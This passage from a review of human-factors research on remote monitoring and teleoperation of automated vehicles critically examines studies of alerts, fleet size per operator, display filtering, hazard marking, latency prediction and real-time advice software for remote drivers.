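Wickens and Colcombe's pilots showed both tendencies. They were students who kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching for conflicts on a small traffic display. When the alert had the lower threshold, they complied with it less but did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted this improvement, reasoning that pilots who trust a silent alert do not need to keep checking the traffic. They concluded that four false alarms for every miss was a better balance than one false alarm for every miss.

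That ratio may not suit remote operators. More than half the aircraft in the experiment were in genuine conflicts, so most alerts were true even at the lower threshold. An operator whose alerts are 91% false has much more reason to ignore them.

The evidence on how false alarms affect people is also inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports driving experiments in which participants ignored the warnings once the researchers introduced false alarms, whether the system was fairly reliable or not. Some earlier simulator studies found that compliance fell as false alarms became more common, while others found little difference. Designers would therefore do better to measure compliance with their own system than to assume it.

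Wickens and Colcombe also tested an alert with an intermediate level, using a border that turned red for a predicted conflict and amber for a possible one. Overall, the three-level alert was no better than the simpler version. In their first experiment, it shortened response times when the joystick task was easy but lengthened them when it was hard.

Operators can also miss an alert entirely. Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 16 people to monitor four simulated vehicles, using either a bank of screens based on a control desk used in industry or a virtual reality copy of it. Over 15 minutes, 36 alerts appeared for five seconds each. Participants had to say a keyword when an alert was relevant, such as a battery falling to one bar, and ignore the other half, such as a battery falling to two bars.

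Kalamkar and colleagues found that participants missed 25% of the relevant alerts when they were only monitoring, and 51.7% when they were also driving a vehicle remotely. Their workload scores rose from 46.8 to 58.2 out of 100. The researchers advise against giving one person both tasks at once. In a second experiment, they rearranged the display for monitoring alone. Participants reacted about 10% faster than with the original screens, but the number of alerts they missed did not change significantly.

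Those alerts were small changes among many other items on screen, and some, such as a frozen camera picture, were hard to spot. Kalamkar and colleagues used them to stand for events that software cannot detect, so operators would probably notice a flashing border more often. Still, operators can act only on the alerts they notice. If software detects 95% of vehicles in trouble and the operator notices 75% of its alerts, the operator will be alerted to only about 71% of the vehicles in trouble.

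### The Coventry experiment

Bogg and Birrell avoided the problem of combined tasks by asking participants only to monitor vehicles. The 24 participants acted as remote operators in a control room. Each completed four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles. When participants thought a vehicle was stuck or had stopped driving itself, they assigned it to another, imaginary operator.

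*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes a 50-inch screen that showed the vehicles as side-by-side videos of a simulated area around Coventry. Each video had a timer that showed whether the vehicle was stationary and for how long. A text message gave the reason for a stop, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and added "Possible Assistance Needed" or "Assistance Needed" where appropriate. The border of the video also changed colour.

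| Border | What the researchers told participants it meant |
|---|---|
| Green | The vehicle is not stopped |
| Amber | The vehicle has stopped, but probably only temporarily, for example at traffic lights |
| Red | The vehicle may have stopped permanently and cannot determine whether it will be able to move |

Bogg and Birrell later tested the amber border alert, which appeared once a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. They designed about 68% of the stops to trigger it.

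Most stops were distractors, which required no action. Others, which the researchers called "Call Dilemmas", were meant to prompt an intervention. In these, the vehicle requested help, stayed put after the light turned green or the traffic ahead moved off, was blocked at a junction, or stopped without reporting a reason. Stops averaged about 20 seconds, and Call Dilemmas about 51 seconds.

### Where the figure of five vehicles comes from

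Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell argue that the estimates varied so widely because most studies combined monitoring vehicles with solving their problems, and some problems take much longer than others. Experts consulted for *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016) thought one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 unmanned aircraft but control no more than three. Decision aids improved the operators' performance but barely changed the number the experts most often gave.

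*Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the 2025 journal paper behind the *Highways News* report, gives results for monitoring alone. Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with between five and seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, handing over vehicles that did not need help. The experiment did not test four or six.

The accounts of performance at nine vehicles conflict. The journal paper's abstract states that people could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The drop among the 24 participants might have been noticeable but not statistically significant, or the two accounts might refer to different measures. This evidence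 is not enough for a company planning its staffing to treat nine as safe.

The press release's claim about safety also goes further than the experiment, which measured how quickly and accurately people responded, not whether anyone would have been hurt. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. They were experienced drivers but had done little monitoring, so trained operators might do better. The trials lasted 15 minutes, and participants might have done worse towards the end of an eight-hour shift.

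Another operator also has to deal with the vehicles that the monitor hands over. At the experiment's rate, five vehicles would produce about 30 Call Dilemmas an hour. If each took two minutes, a modest figure assumed here for illustration, they would fill the second operator's time, and the service would need two people for five vehicles. Problems would be less frequent in a mature service, but the monitor's job would then differ from the one in the experiment, and five might no longer be the best number of vehicles per monitor.

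The figure is even less informative about how much the aids helped, because participants had the timer, messages and coloured borders at every fleet size, and no group did the whole task without them. The study suggests that people can monitor five vehicles with these aids, but it doesn't show how many they could monitor without them.

### What happened without the amber alert

The 2026 paper comes closer to testing an aid. In each trial, the researchers kept the border from turning amber at one vehicle's last stop, although the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Each participant therefore experienced four stops without the alert, of which two were Call Dilemmas and two were distractors.

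Participants were more likely to intervene when the alert was missing, both in the Call Dilemmas (p = .004) and in the distractors (p = .002). The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences in each person's behaviour between the two conditions lean consistently one way. Results this lopsided would be very unlikely if the alert had made no difference, but the p-values do not show how large the effect was. Each person's rate without the alert was also based on only two stops of each kind, so it could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

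With the alert present, participants made fewer unnecessary interventions, but they also made fewer of the interventions that the researchers thought were needed. The paper's title mentions only the first result. Hits and false alarms both fell, as they would if operators had a higher threshold for intervening. The alert seems to have made people more reluctant to intervene, and there is no clear sign that it helped them distinguish a stuck vehicle from one that was waiting.

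Bogg and Birrell acknowledge this and call the alert a "double-edged sword". An unnecessary handover wastes a little of another operator's time, but overlooking a vehicle stuck on a level crossing could be very dangerous.

Longer stops were also more likely to prompt an intervention. The correlation between a stop's duration and the chance of an intervention was .828, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Part of this may come from the design, because the researchers made Call Dilemmas longer than most distractors. But even among distractors, those that prompted an intervention lasted 30.4 seconds on average, compared with 18.9 seconds for distractors overall.

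Of all unnecessary interventions, 53.7% occurred while passengers were getting in or out. These stops were long, at about 45 seconds, and participants could not see what the passengers were doing. One participant said that as time passed without further information, they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate. Some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or further messages about the passengers' progress. A message such as "one passenger still boarding" would address that doubt more directly than a coloured border.

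### Agreement with the vehicle is not accuracy

The text messages had the strongest influence. When a vehicle sent a request for help, participants provided it 92% of the time, and when it sent no request, they did not intervene 94% of the time. These figures measure how often participants acted as the vehicle indicated, not how often they were right to intervene or hold back.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers would also need to check whether the vehicle was right. In some Call Dilemmas, the vehicle did not ask for help, such as when it stopped without giving a reason. A participant who left that vehicle alone would count toward the 94% but make what the researchers considered a mistake.

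Suppose vehicles make 200 stops without asking for help but need it at 20 of them. A participant who stays out 94% of the time intervenes at 12 stops, but the 94% doesn't show whether those 12 needed help. At best, they all did, and the participant misses eight of the 20. At worst, the participant misses all 20 and interrupts 12 vehicles that didn't need help.

The 92% agreement rate has a similar weakness, because an operator who agrees with a vehicle's unnecessary request for help is wrong. High agreement is desirable when the messages are reliable, but it could also reflect automation bias, in which operators follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid did not report it.

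### Other explanations for the result

Bogg and Birrell attribute the extra interventions to two tendencies. One is the Zeigarnik effect, in which an unfinished task creates tension and keeps drawing a person's attention. The other is action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. In their view, a stationary vehicle creates an urge to act, and the alert relieves that urge by giving the operator the impression that the vehicle is aware of its situation.

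The participants' comments about their growing doubts fit this account, and so does the effect of long stops. A simpler possible explanation is that people who saw amber and waited were just following instructions. The researchers had told them that amber meant the vehicle had probably stopped only temporarily. This was almost the opposite of the researchers' original expectation, which was that the amber border would draw attention to vehicles that might be stuck. Describing amber as "check this vehicle" might have increased interventions.

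Participants may also have taken the missing alert for a fault. They had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was "not stopped". If the border stayed green while the timer counted up to 50 seconds, it would have contradicted the timer. A sensible operator might well call for help then, even with no urge to act for its own sake.

The experiment therefore shows how people react when an alert they have come to expect does not appear, but not how they would behave with a display that never had the alert. To find out, researchers could compare a group that has the timer, messages and video without an amber stage with a group that has the amber stage throughout.

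Another problem is that the alert was missing only at the end of a trial, when participants may have been tired, bored or more suspicious of stationary vehicles than at the start. Since this happened in all four trials, some may also have learned to expect something odd at the end. The researchers could have ruled this out by removing the alert at random points.

The researchers compared distractors without an alert only with other distractors of similar duration, but they compared Call Dilemmas without an alert with all the other Call Dilemmas, which varied widely in length. Duration and the vehicle's message both strongly affected what people did, so a difference in either could account for some of the result. The finding for distractors is therefore a little more secure.

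The videos limit what the experiment can show about real decisions. Intervening did not change what happened to the vehicle, no passenger complained about a delay, and no other operator had to deal with an unnecessary handover. Without these consequences, people may call for help more readily than they would at work.

The experimenters also decided which interventions were needed, and where they drew the line is debatable. They classed a vehicle that stays put after the light turns green as a Call Dilemma. Yet when discussing their results, they give the example of a vehicle waiting at a green light for hidden congestion to clear, where intervening would be unnecessary or premature. The two situations could look identical on the screen. A participant who waited 30 seconds to see whether the vehicle would move might be overlooking a problem or exercising good judgement.

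Bogg and Birrell recommend that vehicles send a reassuring message when they are performing as expected and no message when they are unsure, so that silence prompts the operator to intervene. The advantage is that a vehicle whose alert software had failed would also be silent and so attract attention. But an operator watching nine vehicles would have to notice that a message was missing. A vehicle that had misjudged its situation would still send the reassuring message, and the experiment suggests that people would be less likely to help it.

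## Displays that filter, summarise or predict

After an alert directs an operator to a vehicle, the operator still has to find out what is happening around it. The vehicle can send several camera pictures, distance measurements from its laser scanner (lidar), a map, its planned path and dozens of readings about its condition. To make this data more manageable, software can filter it by selecting what to show, summarise it in a mark, a label or a sentence, or project it forward in time to offset latency.

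| Operation | What goes in | What the operator sees | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | All camera pictures and readings, plus the phase of the task or the direction of the operator's head | A few pictures and readings | A cyclist is visible only in a camera picture that the software has hidden |
| Summarising | Camera pictures and lidar data | A box round a pedestrian, a warning symbol or a sentence | A box marks a harmless bin, or a sentence leaves out the child beside the van |
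| Predicting | The vehicle's last known speed and rate of turn, the operator's latest steering, and the delay | A path drawn on the delayed picture | The path clears a kerb that the vehicle is about to hit |

Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. An operator can see that the display has drawn a box around a bin by mistake, but if it wrongly hides a camera picture, nothing on the screen reveals the error. A wrong prediction becomes obvious when the vehicle departs from the predicted path, which may be too late.

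### Deciding what to leave out

Designers of a filter must decide what information an operator can do without, and they usually ask experts. In *Far Out*, a doctoral dissertation at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, Graf (2024) identified 80 pieces of information that remote operators might need. Up to ten experts then rated each of 20 items. Eight of ten gave the top rating to information about obstacles, but only one of nine gave it to the predicted paths of other road users, and three of ten to the vehicle's own position corrected for latency. The experts seem to have cared more about a clear view of the present than about predictions, although they rated descriptions rather than working displays.

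Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, also asked when operators need each item. At the Technical University of Munich, nine experts with at least a year's experience of remote operation rated 57 items as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary in each of five phases, from automated driving through the handover to remote operation and back. Four rated the items for remote assistance and five for remote driving.

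The remote assistance group considered speed, camera video and an indication of who was in control necessary almost all the time, and considered engine speed, oil level and mileage unnecessary in every phase. Maps and route information scored higher for assistance than for driving, and highlighted objects and traffic signs scored lower. With so few people in each group, one person's background could easily shift an average.

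The researchers then built two versions of a remote assistance screen. The static version showed the same items throughout, while the dynamic version showed fewer items when the vehicle was driving itself and added the rest when it needed help. Thirty-six people with no experience of remote operation tried both versions in a clickable mock-up made from photographs of a 50-metre drive through an American neighbourhood. They watched until the vehicle requested help, then clicked on the road to guide it forward. They did not control a real vehicle or deal with latency or moving traffic, and clicking off the road produced only an error message.

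| Measure | Static display | Dynamic display |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Average task time | 76.7 seconds | about 64 seconds |
| Clicks off the road, all participants | 10 | 14 |
| Participants who preferred it | 4 | 11 |

The differences in usability and time were statistically significant. But everyone used the static display first and then repeated the same scene with the dynamic one, so practice could explain both results, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. The time saving is especially hard to attribute to the display because the two versions differed only while the vehicle was driving itself, and the reported times are for guiding it by clicks, when both versions showed the same items. A third of the participants noticed no difference, and another quarter liked both. The study is a reason to test such displays again with half the participants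 starting on the dynamic version, but it provides little evidence that they make operators faster.

A filter based on the participants' ratings of individual items could also hide information that operators need. The participants rated vehicle readings higher than the experts did, and latency, network quality and the current control mode lower. This is understandable, since they had no network or vehicle to worry about. A designer who followed their ratings might remove the latency indicator, leaving an operator with no warning that the picture was becoming out of date.

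Wolf and colleagues had the experts rate only items that would stay on the screen permanently, not brief warnings such as one about low tyre pressure. A sparse display can work well if such warnings appear when needed, but it then depends on alert software, which misses some problems and raises false alarms.

### A full workplace with no unaided comparison

The German Aerospace Center's remote assistance workplace had six monitors and a touchscreen, which showed video, an overview map, vehicle data, disturbance notices, a bird's-eye view and the vehicle's planned path. In a simulation, 34 qualified people rated the workplace favourably.

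However, nobody handled the simulated requests with only video and a map, so the test can't show whether the additional displays saved time, reduced workload or prevented wrong decisions. Wolf and colleagues also criticise the test because it was not designed to identify which items operators needed at which point. The ratings could have been the same even if only the bird's-eye view helped and the other displays got in the way.

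A better test would have the same people handle similar requests with and without the planned path and bird's-eye view, in a varied order, and count their wrong decisions. Giving participants a second task is a common way to measure spare attention, but it would still require this comparison, because operators who managed the second task well might have done equally well without the aids.

### Choosing a camera from the operator's head movements

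A remote driver with both hands on the wheel cannot easily operate a separate camera control. Graf therefore used a camera above the central screen to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. The views from two rear-facing side cameras stayed hidden until the operator turned towards one of them, much as a driver turns to check a wing mirror.

The dissertation compares two versions. In the continuous version, the whole view panned as the operator's head turned. In the discrete version, looking towards the upper left or right of the display opened the corresponding rear view as a small picture on top of the front view.

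Twenty-eight people used both versions in a simulator to steer round a truck blocking the street and a broken-down vehicle. They averaged 0.18 driving errors (collisions or crossings of a solid line) with the small picture and 0.42 when the whole view panned. Their workload while driving averaged 29.8 out of 100 with the small picture and 40.1 with panning. They also called up the extra cameras more often. When they assessed the scene before driving, their situation awareness was almost the same with both versions, at 50% and 49% of answers correct.

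The small picture probably did better because it left most of the front view in place. Graf reports that panning while driving disorientated people. Both conditions used head-controlled cameras, and no participant drove with the side views permanently on screen or called them up with a button on the wheel. The experiment therefore helps a designer choose between the two versions, but it does not show that either is better than an ordinary camera display.

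There is some reason to doubt controls that track the operator's gaze or head. Graf cites earlier work by Latif, in which people who steered a robot with their gaze alone took 33% longer than with a joystick. A head tracker can also misread a movement, and the display might then cover part of the road with an unwanted picture or fail to show the rear view just before a lane change.

### Explaining why the vehicle has stopped

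A summarising display replaces some of the operator's interpretation. Graf tested one for use when a vehicle signals a remote operator to take control. Eighteen people watched recorded street scenes, some without the display and others with it, in which an obstacle or a road closure blocked the vehicle's way. The display outlined the obstacle in the camera image, while a second screen showed lidar data, a map and the likely paths of other road users. Participants pressed a button when they felt ready to take control, then answered questions about the scene.

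With the display, participants answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 31% without it. But they waited 35 seconds on average before pressing the button, rather than 17. Their workload scores barely differed with and without the display.

Part of the improvement may have come from looking for longer. Graf fitted a line to the results and found that each extra second was associated with about half a percentage point more correct answers. At that rate, the additional 18 seconds would account for about nine of the 20 points gained. This estimate is rough because careful people may both look longer and remember more. Graf uses the same line to estimate that an operator could need up to 50 seconds to get 60% of the answers right.

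The result seems to conflict with the field trials from 2004, in which operators gained awareness much faster when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed. The amount of information may explain the difference, since a short failure message takes only a moment to read, while Graf's participants had two screens to study. The participants found the outlined obstacle helpful but thought the map was too prominent, so a smaller display might keep much of the benefit and take less time to read.

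### Marking what the vehicle may have misunderstood

In a later experiment, Graf cut the display down to the camera view and a few warning symbols. A vehicle can't correctly label an object it has failed to recognise, but software can look for places where the vehicle's interpretation does not fit the picture. The method has four steps:

1. A neural network assigns every part of the camera picture to a class, such as road, car or sky.
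2. A second network uses only those classes to generate an artificial picture of the street.
3. The software compares the artificial picture with the real one. If the first network has mistaken a traffic cone for road, the cone will be missing from the artificial picture.
4. Where the difference is large enough to matter, the display shows a warning symbol beside the object.

The symbols therefore direct the operator to places where the vehicle is probably wrong. An ordinary label shows the vehicle's classification of an object, including any mistake. This method can also fail, because the second network might draw an unusual shadow badly and trigger a needless warning, or reproduce an unfamiliar object well enough that no warning appears.

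Graf recruited 15 people to examine a simulated junction where roadworks blocked the vehicle's path. After seven seconds, they answered 40% of the questions correctly with the symbols and 10% without them. After ten seconds, they averaged 80% with the symbols and 37.5% without them, although the dissertation's discussion rounds the 37.5% up to 50%.

These gains are large, but they rest on little data. Each average comes from only four or five scores, and the published statistics are consistent with an analysis of four people. All participants saw the same junction, and the symbols correctly marked the problem. The experiment fixed how long participants could look, so it could not measure how soon they would have taken control. Graf's conclusion that the method shortens takeover times still needs to be tested.

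The symbols could be more useful if they appeared before the vehicle stopped. Graf builds on work by Kuhn and colleagues, who predicted failures of an automated BMW up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. An operator could use those seconds to look at the scene while the vehicle was still moving. Even at that accuracy, most of the warnings could be false, as with other alerts for rare problems.

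### Boxes round hazards

Researchers at Coburg University of Applied Sciences tested a simpler kind of marking as part of a project on driverless shuttles in northern Bavaria. In their study, *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience* (Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner, 2024), 37 people sat at a remote driving desk. Each watched 15 half-minute videos of real street scenes, nine of which contained a hazard. The hazards appeared with no marking, with a box round the relevant person or object, or with a box and a warning sign. Participants could press the brake, but this only ended the video and brought up the questions.

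The boxes made the task feel easier. On a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), participants rated it 2.74 without marking, 2.18 with boxes and 2.17 with boxes and signs, so adding signs made almost no further difference overall. Ratings of how critical the situations were, on a scale from 0 to 10, did not differ significantly between the three conditions (4.10, 4.26 and 4.32). This is reassuring because an aid that made hazards look less serious could encourage operators to take risks.

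Participants also identified hazards somewhat more often with boxes. The boxes improved identification only for objects that hinted at an unseen danger, such as a child's toy car lying between parked cars. Those scenes felt no easier, so difficulty ratings alone would not have revealed this benefit. The task did feel easier when a visible person was about to step into the road or somebody appeared suddenly, but identification did not improve significantly in either case.

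That kind of hazard also caused the most confusion. Six people found the boxes on such objects misleading, and seven did not think that a child's empty trolley or parked bicycles could indicate danger. A box round a toy car draws attention to the toy, but the operator still has to infer that a child might run out to fetch it.

Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that participants became less cautious as the session went on, probably because the videos did not feel like real driving. They recorded reaction times and eye movements but did not analyse them in this paper. They also report no results for misplaced boxes. Software on a real shuttle would sometimes mark a litter bin and miss a pedestrian, and an operator who had learned to look for boxes might be slower to see the pedestrian than one who had never used them.

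### Describing a scene in words

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text, could describe a scene in much more detail than a warning sign. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such technology for transport, proposes an interface for remote operators. The vehicle would send its sensor data, and the operator would see a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The operator could circle a group of people and ask what they were doing, or draw a path and tell the vehicle it was safe to follow.

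The survey describes a possible use but reports no test by operators. *Hierarchical Question-Answering for Driving Scene Understanding Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a working method that generates descriptions of driving scenes through a structured series of questions, but its findings concern the model's performance. FleetAgent, which also describes scenes in words, has not been tested with operators either. A limited search found no experiment in which remote operators used such descriptions, so any claim that the descriptions reduce workload or improve decisions is still speculation.

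An operator with several requests waiting could read a summary such as "delivery van blocking the lane, driver unloading" faster than they could work it out from several camera images. Being able to ask questions would also help when the vehicle's standard messages didn't cover the situation.

Operators are most likely to need a model's description of a scene when the scene is unusual, which is also when the model is more likely to be wrong. If people have gathered round a casualty but are described as waiting to cross, the description will read as smoothly as a correct one. The operator can check it against the video, but that uses some of the time the description was meant to save. A description based on the same classification that made the vehicle stop may repeat the vehicle's mistake. A separate model using the original camera images would be more likely to reveal it.

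A delay of a few seconds could make FleetAgent's alerts too late for a moving vehicle, but it would be acceptable for a shuttle stopped safely at the roadside. A useful first experiment could have operators handle the same stops with video alone, with a short label giving the cause, and with a full description. Some labels and descriptions would have to be wrong, so that researchers could count the bad decisions that followed.

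### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

Predictive displays are mainly for remote driving, where the picture and the operator's commands both arrive late. The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is

d = vt,

where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *t* is the delay in seconds. To convert kilometres per hour into metres per second, divide by 3.6.

Graf assumed that the picture took 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command another 0.2 seconds to reach the vehicle. At 15 kilometres an hour, or about 4.2 metres a second, the vehicle is 0.8 metres ahead of its position in the picture when the picture reaches the operator. Even if the operator reacted instantly, the vehicle would be 1.7 metres ahead of that position by the time the command took effect.

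The last column of the table estimates the total stopping distance. It adds the distance travelled during Graf's 1.15 seconds for operator reaction and brake activation, and a braking distance of v²/2a. The deceleration *a* is assumed, for illustration, to be 5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance while the picture travels (0.2 s) | Distance until a command takes effect (0.4 s) | Full path to a stop |
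|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 8 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 3.3 m | 20 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 5.6 m | 41 m |

### The Predictive Corridor

Graf's Predictive Corridor draws two connected shapes on the delayed picture. The blue one shows where the vehicle will be once the delay has passed. The green one continues from there and shows the path the vehicle would take while braking to a halt if the connection failed. The corridor is as wide as the vehicle, so the driver can judge whether it will fit through a gap.

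To draw the blue part, the software has to estimate how sharply the vehicle is turning. Earlier displays divided the vehicle's rate of turn by its speed, which gives the curvature of its path. However, both measurements come from the vehicle, so they arrive late and do not yet show the driver's latest steering. Graf's method adds the latest steering input, which the software can read at the driver's desk without network delay. It then joins the changing curvatures into a smooth path.

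In a simulated double lane change at 15 kilometres an hour, this method placed the vehicle 7.3% closer to its actual position than the earlier method did. The gain is modest and concerns only the accuracy of the prediction. The green part uses a simpler circular path whose length includes the operator's reaction time. A vehicle that brakes automatically after losing its connection doesn't wait for an operator, so the corridor probably overstates how far it would travel. This error is on the cautious side, but it could lead a driver to think a usable gap was too short.

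Graf then tested the corridor in a driving simulator with 32 people, a constant delay of 0.4 seconds and a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour. Participants steered round cones in a double lane change and made emergency stops before a line. They did each task five times with the corridor and five times without it.

Participants hit slightly fewer cones with the corridor. The dissertation's results show averages of 5.9 cones with it and 6.4 without, a reduction of 8%. Elsewhere the dissertation gives the difference as 0.74 cones, and its summary reports 26% fewer collisions. Even the difference of 0.74 is significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect an improvement but not a decline in driving. The experiment therefore offers weak evidence of a small benefit.

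In the emergency stops, participants halted about half a metre further from the line when they had the corridor. Graf counts this as an improvement because short distances between vehicles contribute to many collisions. But there was no vehicle at the line, and participants already stopped almost four metres short of it without the corridor. The extra distance could reflect a better sense of where their vehicle was or more caution.

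The evidence on workload varies in quality. Graf reports that ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire were 22.5% lower with the corridor. However, the form of the statistical test suggests that it compared six averages, presumably one for each scale, rather than the scores of 32 people. That would not show how consistently participants found the work easier. A thermal camera also measured the temperature difference between forehead and nose, which some researchers use as a sign of mental effort. Without the corridor, this difference rose by 0.31 °C more during the lane change and 0.24 °C more during the stops. Both results were significant, so the questionnaire is not the only evidence of lower workload.

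Drivers may stare at graphics drawn on the camera picture and neglect the street. An eye-tracking analysis found no significant increase in the time participants spent looking at the corridor area, but it covered only 18 people on a course with no pedestrians or other traffic.

Neither task included a lost connection, although the corridor's most distinctive feature is that it shows what happens in that case. A direct test would cut the connection without warning, for example as the driver approached a pedestrian crossing, and compare how often drivers with and without the corridor had kept the crossing clear of the vehicle's stopping path.

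### When the delay changes

Delay is easiest for both drivers and software to handle when it is constant. Hardin and colleagues found that experienced drivers still considered latency a challenge after adapting to it. They also cite research in which variation in latency contributed most to high workload and made lane-keeping less accurate. Graf accepts that the argument for the Predictive Corridor depends on a stable delay.

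Suppose the delay doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, but the software still assumes 0.4. The display will then place the vehicle 5.6 metres behind where it will be when a command takes effect. A driver who relies on it will turn or brake too late, and may do worse than one who has no prediction but leaves a generous margin. The software could reduce this risk by measuring the delay continuously and lengthening the corridor when the connection becomes erratic, though a longer corridor also covers more of the road.

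The movement of other road users adds a further error. A cyclist travelling at 20 kilometres an hour moves 1.1 metres while a picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. If the software projects only the remotely driven vehicle's position forward, the corridor may appear to pass clear of a cyclist who is already inside it. Some predictive displays also forecast the movement of other road users, but a cyclist can swerve in ways the software does not predict.

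Another kind of predictive display generates an estimate of the next video frame. In research, its users experienced lower mental demand and less time pressure, and kept to their lane better. Yet Hardin and colleagues observe that most companies do not seem to use such methods. Without trials on working services, it is unclear whether the benefits would persist with unstable networks and ordinary traffic.

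## Real-time advice to a person driving remotely

A predictive display can show a remote driver where the vehicle will be in half a second, but the driver still has to decide whether to overtake the lorry ahead or stop at the next light. While the vehicle is moving, advice software suggests a decision, which the driver is free to ignore. The software has to work quickly because the right decision can change within a second.

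The main test of such software comes from Bar-Ilan University and the University of Haifa in Israel. In *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023) describe the TeleOperator Advisor, which they built to advise remote drivers who are overtaking a slow vehicle on a motorway or approaching a traffic light that is about to turn red. They conclude that its advice reduces drivers' workload and improves their driving, but their evidence is much stronger for traffic lights than for overtaking.

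### How the advisor chooses an action

The software repeats the same calculation every 30 milliseconds, or about 33 times a second:

1. It selects the few objects that matter. For overtaking, these are the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest vehicles in front and behind in the left lane. At a traffic light, they are the light and the vehicles directly in front and behind.
2. It removes actions that are impossible, too late or premature. It will not suggest overtaking to a driver already in the leftmost lane, for example, or stopping when there is no room left to stop.
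3. It predicts where the other vehicles will be by the time the driver has completed each remaining action, and scores the action against a set of goals.
4. It multiplies each score by the weight of the goal, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

If *w* is the weight of a goal and *m(a)* is the score of action *a* for that goal, the total for the action is

S(a) = w₁m₁(a) + w₂m₂(a) + … + wₙmₙ(a).

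The prediction in the third step depends on the driver, since a slow driver needs a larger gap. Each driver first takes a psychomotor vigilance test, which measures how quickly a person responds to a signal on a screen. The result sets a parameter, ρ, between 0 (very fast) and 1 (very slow). The software multiplies ρ by the average time for a manoeuvre to estimate how long this driver will take. After an overtake lasting *t* seconds, it updates the parameter:

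new ρ = ⅞ρ + ⅛t.

This formula comes from a method for estimating how long data takes to travel across a computer network and back. The formula changes the estimate gradually, so one unusually slow overtake does not dominate it.

The published formulas cannot be quite right. If ρ never exceeds 1, the software never predicts that anyone will take longer than average, and it predicts that a driver with a ρ of 0 will finish instantly. The update can also push ρ above that limit. A driver with a ρ of 0.5 who takes eight seconds to overtake would get a new value of 1.44. The program may rescale these numbers, but the paper does not describe doing so.

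### One overtaking choice

For overtaking, Trabelsi and colleagues assign weights to four goals: avoiding a collision (0.6), avoiding excessive mental load (0.2), keeping a safe distance (0.1) and avoiding emergency braking (0.1). They suggest limiting each goal to a small number of possible scores, such as three.

Suppose a remotely driven car is catching up with a slow lorry, and the left lane is clear except for a car some way behind. The scores in this table are invented, and 0 means poor, 0.5 means fair and 1 means good.

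| Goal (weight) | Overtake | Slow down | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision (0.6) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep a safe distance (0.1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Avoid emergency braking (0.1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Avoid excessive mental load (0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The software would recommend overtaking. A slower driver in the same traffic might still be changing lanes when the car behind arrived. In that case, the scores for avoiding a collision and keeping a safe distance might both fall to 0.5. The total for overtaking would then be 0.55, and the software would recommend slowing down instead.

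When weighted scores are added up, enough small advantages can outweigh a greater risk of collision. With these weights, an action that scores 0.5 for collision avoidance and 1 for everything else totals 0.70, while an action that scores 1 for collision avoidance and 0 for everything else totals 0.60. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a higher weight for collision avoidance or a rule that forbids the riskier action.

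Saving time is also not one of the four goals, so the system can recommend overtaking only if it seems safer or less demanding than staying behind the lorry. However, the researchers later judged the advice partly by how efficiently people overtook.

### The version that people used

The participants in the experiment did not receive advice calculated this way. Trabelsi and colleagues had too little data on remote drivers to estimate the scores, so they wrote rules by hand that were meant to pick the action that would have scored highest. The software recommended overtaking, with a green arrow drawn on the road, only if all of these conditions held:

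- There was a lane to the left.
- The vehicle ahead was no more than 12 seconds away, and a collision with it was at least two seconds off.
- Traffic in the driver's own lane was no faster than in the left lane.
- The software had not advised slowing down in the previous 0.3 seconds.
- At constant speeds, no vehicle in the left lane would come within 0.25 seconds of the driver's car during the manoeuvre.

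The system showed a red triangle, meaning "slow down", if a collision was less than two seconds away and the car was moving at 1.2 metres per second or more. Otherwise it showed nothing. Separate rules determined when it displayed a stop sign before a traffic light. The researchers adapted these rules from earlier work on how drivers behave at junctions and set the values by trial and error.

One advantage of the rules over the weighted sum is that a driver two seconds from hitting a lorry gets no green arrow, however convenient overtaking might be. But some of the margins are small. At 90 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels a little over six metres in 0.25 seconds, and the prediction assumes that nobody in the left lane speeds up. The 0.3-second pause stops the arrow and triangle from flickering, but advice to overtake could still replace a warning to slow down almost at once.

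The experiment therefore tested a set of rules and symbols. It offers no evidence that the weights are well chosen or that the scoring method would give better advice than a simpler one.

### The experiment

The 22 participants were 15 men and seven women with an average age of 27. Nineteen were third-year or master's students in computer science, and 18 had at least four years' driving experience. They drove in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a front camera, two rear-facing side cameras and a navigation map. They steered, accelerated and braked with the arrow keys on a keyboard.

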